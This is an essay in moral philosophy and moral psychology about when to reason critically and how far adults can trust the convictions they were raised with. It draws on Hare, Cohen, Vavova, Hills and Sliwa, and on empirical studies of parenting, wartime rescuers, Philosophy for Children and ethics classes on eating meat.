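R. M. Hare (1919–2002) gives the most explicit account of when to stop and reason. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguishes two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles from their upbringing, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. These principles have to be simple enough to teach and to apply quickly. They are more than rules of thumb, because a well-raised person feels bad about breaking one.

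These principles can conflict. Hare imagines that he has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river at Oxford when an old friend from Australia turns up, in town only for the afternoon and hoping to see the colleges. He ought both to take the children and to show his friend round. Consulting his intuitions again will not help, because both duties came from them.

A person needs critical thinking to settle conflicts between the rules they were taught, and to choose which principles to live by and teach. Critical thinking relies only on logic and the facts. The thinker looks for a judgement they could accept for every case exactly like this one, whichever person's place they occupied. Hare argues that this means giving equal weight to the equally strong preferences of everyone affected, which makes critical thinking utilitarian. When choosing principles, the thinker asks which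 would do the most good if people accepted them, given how people really behave. A principle that allowed lying whenever it did more good than harm would do poorly by this standard, because people would overestimate the good their lies did.

Hare describes two imaginary characters. The archangel knows everything, thinks instantly and has no bias, so he can use critical thinking all the time. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, cannot use it at all and has to get his principles from others. Hare thinks each of us resembles both of them to some degree, at different times.

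Several things make critical thinking unsafe for anyone other than Hare's ideal reasoner, the archangel. Suppose a driver scrapes a parked car and wonders whether to leave a note. She is upset and in a hurry, and she does not know whether the owner can afford the repair. She would also like to keep her money, so she will easily persuade herself that the insurance will pay. If she drives off this time, it will be easier to do it again. Hare would tell her to leave the note without working anything out, even if driving off seems slightly better, because her judgement is more likely to be wrong than the principle is.

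Critical thinking is therefore mostly for when one is calm, when principles conflict, or when a case is too unusual for them. But conflicts and unusual cases often arise when there is no time to think calmly. Hare answers that experienced people also acquire principles about when to think critically. This is sensible, but it means that recognising the right occasion also depends on training.

### Williams's objection

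Bernard Williams objected that people could not really live on both levels. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that a disposition such as honesty or loyalty is also a way of seeing things. A loyal woman thinks that her friend's troubles matter in themselves. In Hare's theory, her loyalty is valuable because loyal people do more good on the whole. If she keeps this in mind, she is treating her loyalty as a means to an end, which is not how a loyal person thinks. If she forgets it whenever she deals with her friend, she has to keep her theory separate from her feelings, which people cannot fully do.

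Hare answered an earlier form of this objection in *Moral Thinking*. He said that a general in battle can think about tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the principles of war he learned in training at the same time. Good generals do this, and Hare said he did his own moral thinking in much the same way. He also held that critical thinking itself gives us reason to have firm dispositions, so understanding why they are useful is no reason to loosen them.

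The comparison with the general shows that people can think on two levels, but it also tends to support Williams's other point. Generals value concentration of force only as a way to win, and drop it when it will not help. A better example for Hare would be a father who knows that children do better when their parents love them. Knowing this does not make him love his daughter any less. But the benefit to children is not his reason for loving her, and she would have reason to feel uneasy if he were ready to stop whenever he calculated that stopping would do more good.

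Williams's objection is therefore serious for someone who recalculates often, but much less serious for someone who does so a few times in her life, when her convictions already conflict. It applies less to the Confucian account, because the man who pulls his sister-in-law out of the river acts from the same respect for her that normally keeps him from touching her. He can decide what to do without setting that respect aside.

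### A promise about seizures

Suppose a woman promised her brother that she would never tell anyone about his seizures. A year later he takes a job driving a school bus without telling his employer about the seizures, and children may die if she keeps her promise.

All three accounts would let her tell, but each describes her act differently. In *On Benefits*, Seneca says a promise binds us only if circumstances stay as they were when we made it. He will go out to dinner in the cold because he said he would, but not in a snowstorm. By this reasoning, she never promised to keep quiet about a bus driver. Hare thinks she breaks a real promise and should feel bad about it even though she is right, because someone who felt nothing would soon break promises for worse reasons. The Confucians can also accept that she breaks it. Mencius says a great man does not always keep his word, and Confucius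 ranks people who always keep theirs only third among those who deserve to be called gentlemen.

Confucius and Hare also differ about how much weight she should give her brother's interests. When a lord praises a man for testifying that his father stole a sheep, Confucius replies that in his district fathers and sons cover up for each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether this applies however serious the offence, and the passage does not settle it. Endangering a bus full of children is much more serious than stealing a sheep, so she may tell. But if her brother's seizures were rare and he drove a van alone at night, a Confucian might have her keep his secret longer while she kept trying to persuade him. Hare's critical thinking gives her brother's livelihood no more weight than a stranger's, although Hare would defend family loyalty as a good principle for everyday life.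 He would have her tell as soon as she was reasonably sure that the danger to other drivers outweighed what her brother stood to lose.

Her motives matter too. Suppose she and her brother have been quarrelling over their mother's house. Hare would treat this mainly as a reason to distrust her reasoning. Seneca would add that if she tells to punish him, she acts shamefully even though the children are safer. A Confucian would ask whether she usually keeps her word, because telling is an exception only for someone who normally keeps secrets. Her record affects how we should judge her, but the children are in the same danger either way, and she should still tell.

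If the bus leaves at seven tomorrow, she still has time to ring her brother tonight. If he says his doctor has cleared him to drive, she can ask for proof. Otherwise, she can give him until six to call his employer, and make the call herself if he does not.

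## How far can adults trust the convictions they were raised with?

A woman who reports her brother's seizures to the bus company has decided that children's lives matter more than a promise. Her parents probably taught her both to keep promises and to protect children. In a family that put loyalty to relatives first, she might have learned to keep quiet and felt just as sure that she was right. Plato's adopted son loses his convictions because someone refutes them. The woman has heard no new argument against hers, but she may wonder how far to trust them once she notices that other parents would have given her different ones.

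### Twins and graduate students

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) grew up in a communist family in Montreal and kept the egalitarian views he learned there. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he imagines identical twin sisters raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Roman Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, but each has heard the other's arguments before and knows how to answer them. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep disagreeing so firmly. They still agree about Christianity, but meeting a third sister who is Jewish would challenge that belief, and meeting a fourth who is an atheist would challenge their belief in God.

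Cohen admits that he would lose some confidence in his egalitarianism if he discovered a lost twin who was raised in a politically moderate home and tolerated some inequality, even if the twin had no argument he had not already heard. He thinks an imaginary twin should trouble us just as much as a real one.

Cohen's other main example comes from academic philosophy rather than religion or politics. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true merely because of what the words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on more than that. He then read an article by Harvard's W. V. O. Quine, who denied that there were any analytic truths. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were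 not good. But most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he could not believe this was an accident. He concluded that, in some sense, he believed in the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

### Cohen's argument

Cohen turns the difficulty into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is irrational to believe something instead of a rival view when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
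2. You lack good reason to prefer it when you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival view.
3. Many people who hold beliefs from their upbringing can easily come to see that they hold them, instead of rival ones, because of that upbringing and not because they have better grounds.
4. Those beliefs are therefore irrational.

Cohen is not sure that the argument is sound. He finds it paradoxical because its premises look right, yet we do not normally think a thoughtful Catholic is irrational. Both twins may have reasons for their beliefs and may have examined them carefully, but neither can point to anything except upbringing to explain why they reached different conclusions.

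The first premise is hard to deny, but the third is true only of some beliefs. A man who believes that the earth is round might have believed it was flat if his parents had, but he can reasonably say that his grounds are overwhelming. The twins cannot say this because, as Cohen observes, many Catholics would admit that Presbyterians have grounds as good as their own. The belief that it is wrong to torture people for fun seems more like the belief that the earth is round than like Catholicism, since hardly anyone has made a serious case against it.

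A Catholic could reply that she understands the case for Catholicism more deeply than outsiders do. Cohen often dismissed attacks on Marxism as superficial for this reason. But the Catholic has no reason to think that her sister understands the case for Presbyterianism any less deeply.

The second premise is more doubtful than Cohen allows. The political philosopher Brian Barry gave him the example of two people who see the same play and disagree about how good it is. Both have reasons, both admit that the reasons are not conclusive, and neither seems irrational. Cohen answers that each can keep his opinion if he thinks he is the better judge of plays, but that it is odd for them to do so if they put the disagreement down to their different backgrounds. Some philosophers would side with Barry, because they think the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational, as when a jury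 splits over a difficult case. But even if both twins are rational, they cannot both be right where they disagree, so a twin who cares about the truth still has reason to worry.

Other critics are harsher. Boot's essay *Paradoxes of Conviction*, which borrows Cohen's title, calls the argument fallacious. A review of Cohen's book in New Left Review finds the charge of irrationality strained, since few people would call their beliefs irrational merely because a case they hadn't heard might be just as strong. That is true of most people, but Cohen had studied the case from Harvard closely.

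One could also accept the conclusion and give up every religious and political belief that came from upbringing. Cohen suspects that this would make life dull, and he points out that it would not be enough, because the Oxford example shows that one would have to give up quite technical beliefs too. It seems more useful to find out which inherited beliefs the argument really undermines.

### Does the origin of a belief matter?

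White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that the origin of a belief adds anything to the ordinary problem of disagreement. On his view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard think he is wrong. White then imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any it did have would reject the distinction. He agrees that Cohen should still worry, but suggests this is because clever and well-informed people would find the opposite view convincing, so the worry is still about disagreement.

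Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that a belief can have a suspicious origin even if nobody disagrees with it. If we learned that a dictator had brainwashed all of us, our agreement would be no comfort. She treats disagreement and suspicious origins as two kinds of evidence of a mistake, which often point to different mistakes. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably just made a slip, whereas a bad influence can distort a person's thinking much more widely. This matters for upbringing because in a village where everyone shares a prejudice, there may be no disagreement to notice.

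The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief could ignore its origin and count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to the truth. Vavova uses a thought experiment to show what is wrong with this. A woman watches a video, then reads data about pet therapy for chronically ill old people and finds it convincing. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw a video with hidden messages that made them misread the data, but they will not say which video she saw. She cannot reply that pet therapy works and so she must have seen the harmless video, because her judgement that it works is what is in doubt.

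Vavova draws a principle from cases like this. A person should revise her confidence in a belief, as far as she can, to the extent that she has good independent reason to think it is mistaken. An independent reason is one that does not rely on the belief itself or on the arguments and evidence for it. Vavova rejects the stronger demand that a person prove she is reliable before she believes anything, because it leads to general scepticism.

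On Vavova's principle, Cohen probably should have been less confident. Apart from his view of the analytic/synthetic distinction, he had no reason to think Oxford trained philosophers better than Harvard did, yet one of the two was apparently leading its students into error. He would have had an excuse for his confidence if, for example, Quine had been so charismatic that his students believed whatever he said, while A. J. Ayer at Oxford had been dull. Vavova does not suggest this was so.

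### A racist upbringing and a decent one

The principle applies to moral beliefs. Suppose a man grew up in a town where white families taught their children that black people were dishonest. At thirty he reads the town's history and learns that these families regularly paid black workers less than promised, and that calling the workers liars helped them get away with it. They also kept their children away from black people and mocked anyone who spoke well of them. He can discover all this without assuming anything about whether black people are honest, so he has an independent reason to think his upbringing misled him. He cannot answer that he was lucky to grow up among people who knew the truth. He should lose confidence in the belief even before he hears direct evidence against it.

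By contrast, a woman might believe she shouldn't be cruel to people weaker than herself. She too believes this because her parents taught her to, but they had nothing to gain by deceiving her about it, they let her ask questions, and people with very different backgrounds teach their children the same. She has learned where her belief came from and found no sign that something went wrong, so she can keep it.

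Her parents may also have taught her that a daughter must look after her elderly parents at home, no matter how much she has to give up. They had something to gain from this belief, and thoughtful people from equally good homes disagree with it, so she should hold it less firmly than the belief about cruelty, even though the same loving parents taught her both. An ordinary decent upbringing therefore deserves a good deal of trust, though more on some subjects than on others.

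One weakness of the principle is that the man can use it only because he found out about the town's past. If everyone he knew had told him the same false history, he might have had no independent reason to doubt his belief and could have kept it without violating the principle. The principle would then be easiest to satisfy for people whose upbringing cut them off most completely from the truth. Vavova could reasonably reply that nobody can respond to evidence they do not have, but sometimes a person knows enough to look for it.

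Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the worry can still give a person a practical reason to investigate. A man who knows only that everyone who taught him about black people was white might be in this position with some of his milder opinions about them. He need not give up all those opinions immediately, but he ought to get to know some black people and find out whether what he heard was true.

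### Can an upbringing check itself?

A person who investigates still has to interpret what she finds. Sher (2001) points out in *But I Could Be Wrong* that a different upbringing would have given us different habits of moral judgement as well as different moral beliefs. A person can therefore either take her upbringing on trust or check it using judgement that the same upbringing formed. The man from the racist town, for example, might read about the unpaid wages and conclude that the employers had been generous to pay anything.

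Sher thinks the problem is much worse for moral beliefs than for factual ones. He says that few of his factual beliefs are in dispute among thoughtful people who merely weigh the evidence differently. When there is such a dispute, as over why poverty persists from one generation to the next, he thinks both sides should be diffident. But if members of another society blame diseases on spirits because they don't know about microorganisms, he can see why his background is better. In a moral dispute, it is often harder to say what the other side has missed.

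His answer is practical. Someone who has to decide what to do cannot wait until she has shown that her judgement is sound. Doing nothing is also a decision, and following someone else requires her to judge whom to follow. Because she cannot avoid using her own judgement, it can be reasonable to act on it even though she knows it may be wrong.

This is a good answer to someone who is too worried about her upbringing to act at all. But it gives her no reason to think that her convictions are true, and the man from the racist town could give the same answer when he refuses to hire a black applicant. He has to decide about the applicant somehow, but he isn't limited to the opinions he had at eighteen, and he needs a way to improve them.

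Coherentists, who hold that beliefs support one another rather than resting on a separate foundation, say that nobody has to examine all her beliefs at once. She can test a few of them against the others, and later test some of those. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people in this situation to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, as long as they have others to stand on.

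The man's parents probably also taught him that it is wrong to cheat people of their pay and to accuse them without evidence. He can use these convictions to criticise what his parents said about black people, even though they taught him both. An upbringing rarely shapes a person's judgement so uniformly that no part of it can correct another. Sher makes a related point about theories on which our moral beliefs merely rationalise the power of the privileged. Even if such a theory were true, he says, it would not make reflection useless, since people propose it to reveal a hidden mistake.

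However, the man could also make his beliefs consistent by deciding that cheating workers is wrong only when they are white. He cannot work out which belief to give up from coherence alone. He has a reason to keep the general rule if he has found that black workers need their wages, and resent losing them, just as he would. The coherentist method works much better for someone who keeps adding facts and other people's objections to the beliefs he started with.

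### Hills on understanding

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills says that mature adults have strong reasons to think about moral questions for themselves, and that "refusing to do so is unacceptable". An adult may wonder why she should bother if her own judgement comes from her upbringing anyway and she could go on taking the word of good parents. Hesiod would have thought this respectable, since he ranked listening to good advice second only to understanding for oneself.

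Hills accepts that people can get true moral beliefs, and even moral knowledge, from testimony, or what others tell them. But she argues that morality also calls for understanding why something is right or wrong, which she explains as a set of abilities. Suppose a man's mother told him never to make fun of a colleague's stammer. He understands why he shouldn't if he can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in his own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and give the reason when he starts from the conclusion. He must also be able to do this in similar cases, such as seeing why he should not imitate a customer's accent. His mother cannot give him these abilities just by telling him that mocking the stammer is wrong, because he has to practise them.

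One benefit is that he will judge correctly in cases his mother never mentioned. Another concerns the moral worth of his actions. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does so only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is not responding to the reasons that make it right, so she thinks his action is right but has no moral worth. She thinks a virtuous person is her own moral compass. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* connects this with Aristotle's remark that such a person sees what is true in every situation.

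Hills thinks some people should not yet imitate the virtuous person. A temperate person can drink one glass of wine and stop, but someone who knows he will not stop should not try it. Similarly, she says, some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. In her later article, she treats deference as usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable.

### Sliwa on asking for advice

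Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that there is any general problem with taking someone's word about morality. People do it whenever they take moral advice. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money, which they may doubt even if they know the parents would happily pay. Because they would benefit from a yes, they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Sliwa thinks they may do worse if they keep thinking about it after that, since they could easily talk themselves out of unwelcome advice.

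A friend may also be better at making a particular distinction. A schoolgirl who cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her may ask someone with more experience, much as a junior doctor asks a colleague to look at an X-ray.

Some examples of moral deference seem disturbing, but Sliwa blames something other than the deference. Sam sees a child drowning and rings a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is alarming that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, he had better ask. Eleanor decides that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Sliwa thinks her mistake is to rely on one person's word about a question on which many thoughtful people disagree. Another friend, just as trustworthy, could have told her the opposite. The owner of a painting would make the same mistake if experts disagreed about whether it was a Monet and he simply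 believed one of them.

Sliwa also denies that testimony stands in the way of moral worth. A friend can explain why an act is cruel as well as say that it is wrong. If Sam knows that his friend is more likely to be right, he deserves blame for relying on his own judgement, even if he happens to reach the right answer. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* takes a middle position, arguing that testimony can give people moral understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly a matter of deferring to the speaker.

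Sliwa makes a strong case for asking advice, but her reasons do not support simply deferring to one's upbringing. An adult who takes her parents' word on a controversial question is much like Eleanor, because a different home would have given her a different answer, as Cohen's twins discovered. The couple chose their adviser because she was impartial, but nobody chooses her parents, and parents are seldom impartial about what their children owe them. The couple can also tell their friend the details of their situation, while a woman who relies on something her father said when she was nine cannot be sure he had a situation like hers in mind. If he is still alive, she can ask him why he said it and may learn the reason for it.

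### Could moral beliefs rest on testimony alone?

Jones (2025) goes much further than Sliwa. *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* argues that we should take seriously the idea that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from what other people tell us. On this view, a person with no training in philosophy can be justified in believing that kicking dogs for fun is wrong, because her mother told her so.

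Jones's most interesting evidence is that there are no moral prodigies. Some children do mathematics at the level of trained adults, but no child has written a great work of moral philosophy, and we do not ask children for moral advice. Jones would expect a few children to be brilliant at moral reasoning if people could reach moral truths by intuition alone, as some think they reach mathematical ones. The absence of such children is unsurprising if moral justification has to come from other people.

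But inexperience would explain the absence of moral prodigies at least as well, and it was Aristotle's reason for denying that young mathematicians have practical wisdom.

There is also the obvious objection that the first person to teach a moral truth could not have learned it from anyone. Jones replies that this is a problem only if speakers must already have knowledge in order to pass it on, which not every theory of testimony requires. Jones ends by separating the question of what justifies our moral beliefs from whether they are reliable. On this view, a boy of six in the racist town may be justified in believing what his parents say about black people, even though they are wrong. That seems fair, since he has little else to go on. But Jones treats justification from testimony as defeasible, which means that later evidence can cancel it, and by thirty the man has such evidence because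 he has read about the wages.

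## Which kinds of upbringing leave people able to judge for themselves?

Two brothers from the racist town could read the same history of unpaid wages, and only one of them might begin to doubt their parents. Many philosophers would explain the difference by how each boy was taught as well as what he was taught. Peters and Curren both expect that children who are given reasons will reason better than children who are only rewarded and punished. Plato adds that exposure to argument too early can ruin young people. These are claims about cause and effect, so researchers can test them. They have run experiments on early argument, but most of what they know about parents comes from comparing families.

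### Explaining, punishing and withdrawing love

Suppose a five-year-old boy pushes another child off a swing. His mother can smack him. She can turn her back and say she doesn't like boys who push. Or she can point out that the other boy has cut his knee, and ask what might make him feel better. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman called these methods power assertion, love withdrawal and induction.

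Hoffman thought induction worked best because it makes the child think about the victim. Most small children feel some distress when another child cries. When the mother explains that her son caused the crying, his distress becomes guilt. A smack makes him think about himself, and coldness makes him worry whether his mother still loves him. Hoffman thought parents still had to apply some pressure, since a boy who wants the swing needs some reason to stop and listen. But if he is too frightened or angry, he will not take in what his mother tells him.

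Hoffman and Saltzstein (1967), in *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development*, examined how parents' methods of discipline related to the moral development of children aged about twelve or thirteen. Their measures included how much guilt the children attributed to wrongdoers when completing a story, and which children their classmates considered thoughtful. Middle-class children whose mothers used a lot of induction generally did better, and those whose mothers relied on power assertion did worse. Love withdrawal made little consistent difference. The pattern was much weaker for fathers and for working-class families. Krevans and Gibbs (1996), in *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline*, found that children whose parents favoured induction were more empathic, and that more empathic children were more helpful.

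These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Parents are more likely to explain things to a child who looks sorry and to smack one who laughs. Parents who explain things may also be calmer, and their children may inherit that temperament.

Guilt and kindness are also different from independent judgement. A mother in the racist town could have used induction every time her son hurt a white child, and he might have grown up tender-hearted towards white people only. Hoffman suggested that children remember what their parents explained but forget who explained it, and so come to feel that the rule is their own, which may be why adults seldom feel that they are obeying their mothers when they tell the truth. But people can feel that a rule is their own without having a reason for it.

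### Parents who support autonomy

A second line of research comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. In this theory, parents support a child's autonomy when they give reasons for rules, take the child's feelings seriously and offer choices where they can. They can still be strict. A father who says "I know you're enjoying the game, but your grandmother is expecting us" is supporting his daughter's autonomy even if she has no choice about going.

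Grolnick and Ryan (1989), in *Parent Styles Associated with Children's Self-Regulation and Competence in School*, interviewed the parents of primary-school children and rated how much the parents supported their children's autonomy. Children of more supportive parents were more likely to say they did their schoolwork because they saw the point of it, and their teachers thought them more competent. Vasquez, Patall and colleagues (2016), in *Parent Autonomy Support, Academic Achievement, and Psychosocial Functioning*, combined thirty-six studies and found that children whose parents supported their autonomy tended to have better school results and better mental health.

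This gives some support to Kant's hope that adults could restrain children without breaking their will. But psychologists in this tradition call people autonomous when they act willingly. A boy who cheerfully does his homework because he has adopted his parents' view of it counts as autonomous, even if he has never wondered whether they are right. The research therefore provides little evidence about whether he could disagree with them on a moral question.

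The two lines of research also conflict slightly. Hoffman welcomes guilt, while researchers on autonomy count making a child feel guilty as a form of parental control. The conflict mostly disappears if we ask what the guilt is about. A mother who says "Look, his knee is bleeding" gives the boy on the swing a fact he can check, whereas if she says "After all I've done for you", he has only her disappointment to go on. A tired parent can easily slip from the first to the second.

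### The people who hid Jews

Rescuers of Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe are an obvious place to look for independent judgement, since they acted against the law and often against their neighbours. The sociologist Samuel Oliner survived the war as a boy in Poland because a Catholic woman helped him. In *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), he and Pearl Oliner compared interviews with 406 rescuers to interviews with 126 people who had lived under the same occupation but rescued no one.

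Rescuers more often remembered their parents explaining what the child had done wrong and suggesting how to put it right, and they recalled less physical punishment. Non-rescuers were more likely to remember punishments that seemed unconnected with anything they had done. Rescuers' parents had also said more about caring for others, including people unlike themselves, and less about obedience. This is largely what Hoffman would have predicted.

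However, the Oliners were asking old people about childhoods that had ended before the war, and what happened later may have changed their memories. A woman honoured for her courage may remember her parents more favourably as a result, and a man ashamed of having done nothing may blame a harsh father. The sample is also selective, because the Oliners could interview only people who had survived and were willing to talk. The Germans killed some rescuers, and we cannot know how their parents had treated them.

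Opportunity matters too. Varese and Yaish (2000) reanalysed the Oliners' data in *The Importance of Being Asked* and found that most rescuers began because someone asked them for help, and that nearly everyone who was asked agreed. Some of the people who did nothing may have had much the same character as the rescuers but never been asked.

More surprisingly, the Oliners report that only about one rescuer in ten first acted mainly from their own principles. Roughly half acted because a person or group whose standards they respected, such as a priest or a resistance network, expected it of them. Most of the others acted out of sympathy for a particular person in danger. By the usual definition, many rescuers were showing deference. But they still had to decide to listen to the priest and ignore the police, and Jimenez credits Aristotle's well-raised learner with this kind of choice. Teaching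 children whom to trust may do as much good in a crisis as teaching them to reason alone.

### Arguing about dilemmas at school

Researchers can study the effects of argument in schools, where they can decide which pupils take part. Blatt and Kohlberg (1975), in *The Effects of Classroom Moral Discussion upon Children's Level of Moral Judgment*, had pupils regularly argue about invented dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. These pupils tended to move up a fraction of a stage on Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning, while pupils who didn't have the discussions changed little. Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985), in *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?*, reviewed fifty-five studies of moral education and found that discussing dilemmas produced modest gains, which were larger among adults than schoolchildren.

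All fifty-five used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read dilemmas and rank the considerations that bear on them. Phillips-Garrett (2022), in *Moral Transformation, Identity, and Practice*, objects that teachers too often treat a higher score on this test as proof that students have developed morally. The test measures how well someone recognises good reasons in a story. She reports that most students told researchers their improved reasoning had not changed their everyday choices. What people say they would do in a hypothetical dilemma also predicts very poorly what they do in a real one.

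Pupils who discuss moral dilemmas get somewhat better at discussing them. This counts only slightly against Plato. They can evidently still tell good reasons from bad, but he feared for their conduct, and a clever cynic could score well on the test.

### Philosophy for Children

Philosophy for Children, which the American philosopher Matthew Lipman began around 1970, teaches argument to pupils much younger than those Plato had in mind. In a typical session, the class sits in a circle, hears a story and votes on a question to discuss, perhaps whether it is ever all right to take away someone's freedom. Pupils must give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with one another, and teachers encourage them to drop an opinion when they hear a good argument against it. At the end, each child may give a last thought, which nobody may contradict.

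*Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015) reports a trial of the programme in 48 English primary schools. The researchers chose 22 at random to start in 2013, while the other 26 waited. After about a year of roughly weekly sessions, pupils who had been aged nine or ten at the start had made about two months' more progress in reading and maths than those in the waiting schools, but not in writing. However, the philosophy pupils had started slightly behind the others and only narrowed the gap, and a group that starts behind by chance will often catch up a little anyway. The result soon attracted public criticism. Camden reported that the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that paid for the trial, defended its methods.

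The charity then paid for a larger trial. Lord, Dirie and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of philosophy for children*, compared 75 schools that received the programme with 123 that did not. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of the effectiveness of philosophy for children* (2017), lists a final enrolment of 7,677 pupils. This time the programme made no difference to reading or maths. It also made no difference to whether pupils said they were good at explaining their ideas or could work with someone who held different opinions.

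The larger trial is the better guide to what happens when a school signs up, but a weaker one to what philosophy does for a child who gets it every week. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level after two years, and six were not running it at all. The charity also doubts that two survey questions could detect a change in character. The teachers' views of the programme were much more favourable than the measured results, and 96% of them thought their pupils had become more respectful of other people's opinions. They may have noticed something that the survey didn't measure, but they had also put a good deal of work into the programme, and people tend to think such work was worthwhile.

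*Non-cognitive impacts of Philosophy for Children*, by Siddiqui, Gorard and See, looked more directly at social skills, surveying 2,722 pupils in 42 schools. Pupils who had done philosophy rated themselves slightly higher on communication and teamwork, by 0.10 and 0.15 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pupils' ratings vary). On empathy the difference was only 0.01. The schools were not assigned at random. The philosophy schools had wanted the programme, the comparison schools came from a different trial, and the two groups of pupils differed from the start. When Siddiqui and colleagues allowed for such differences, the programme seemed to contribute little.

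None of these studies tested whether children could judge a moral question for themselves or how they behaved when no teacher was watching. Their most useful finding for Plato's question is the lack of visible harm. If weekly argument made nine-year-olds lawless, their teachers would probably be the first to report it, and the teachers mostly reported better behaviour. A few children found some topics upsetting. However, the programme teaches children to take turns and to change their minds gracefully, so we can infer little from it about what happens when they argue to win.

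### An ethics class and the campus canteen

Conduct is hard to measure. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, an earlier review by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that teaching ethics had no overall effect on behaviour, but they were too few to be conclusive.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, looked at what students bought for lunch. In four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, about half the discussion groups spent a week on the ethics of eating meat and the rest on the ethics of giving to charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed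 it for fifty minutes and could watch a short film at home. The researchers then obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made with their campus cards before and after the class.

Among purchases of at least $4.99, which excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Among the researchers, Cokelet had expected a drop, as had Singer, who is a well-known advocate of vegetarianism. Schwitzgebel had wrongly expected no detectable change, partly because philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more than other professors do but report eating about as much of it.

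The experiment had weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students to groups strictly at random, and every teaching assistant who led a meat group was a vegetarian. Only a third of the students used the $10 campus restaurant vouchers the researchers sent them, and just 10% of those in each group chose a meal without meat.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tried again with 730 students. This time most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians, and only half the groups saw the film. The students in the comparison group were not taking any of the courses.

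| Study | Group | Purchases with meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2020 | Studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2023 | Studied meat, with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2023 | Studied meat, no film | 50% | 47% |
| 2023 | Took none of the courses | 52% | 53% |

*Purchases of at least $4.99.*

The small drop without the film could be chance. When the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat fell from 30% to 25% in the groups without the film. That drop is just large enough to be unlikely by chance, but they had receipts for only 57 of these students. Much of the effect may have come from the film, which included footage from factory farms, because pictures tend to move people more than arguments do.

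Other researchers have found similar effects. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante gave economics students a talk on meat, health and the climate, and reported that the students ate less meat for three years (*Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years*, 2023). In one of the two British studies in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), about 20% of students who watched a video on the environment or on animal farming chose a plant-based dinner, compared with none of those who watched an unrelated video. The study had only 102 students, too few to show that either video worked by itself.

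It is less clear that the Riverside students were judging for themselves. In the second study, students with meat-eating teaching assistants cut down almost as much as those with vegetarian ones, which suggests that they weren't copying their teachers. Copying one another is harder to rule out. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for a day. Overall 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. In one room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, and others seemed to follow, which would mean they deferred to a classmate.

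Opinions also changed more than behaviour did. After the class in the second study, 54% of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, up from 37%. Yet among those who agreed, 35% of the larger purchases contained meat, compared with 50% among those who did not. Aristotle would have expected this, because an hour of argument can persuade a student that eating a burger is wrong, but after years of eating burgers, she still has the habit.

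### Plato's fear of lawlessness

In Plato's story of the adopted son, a young man whose inherited beliefs are refuted is left to follow his pleasures. The students in the meat class, most of them well under thirty, gave up a little of a pleasure after the class refuted, or at least challenged, a belief that many of them had probably brought from home. That belief had permitted the pleasure, so losing the belief gave them no new freedom to indulge. Some inherited beliefs permit desires instead of restraining them, and arguing against such a belief can make people stricter with themselves.

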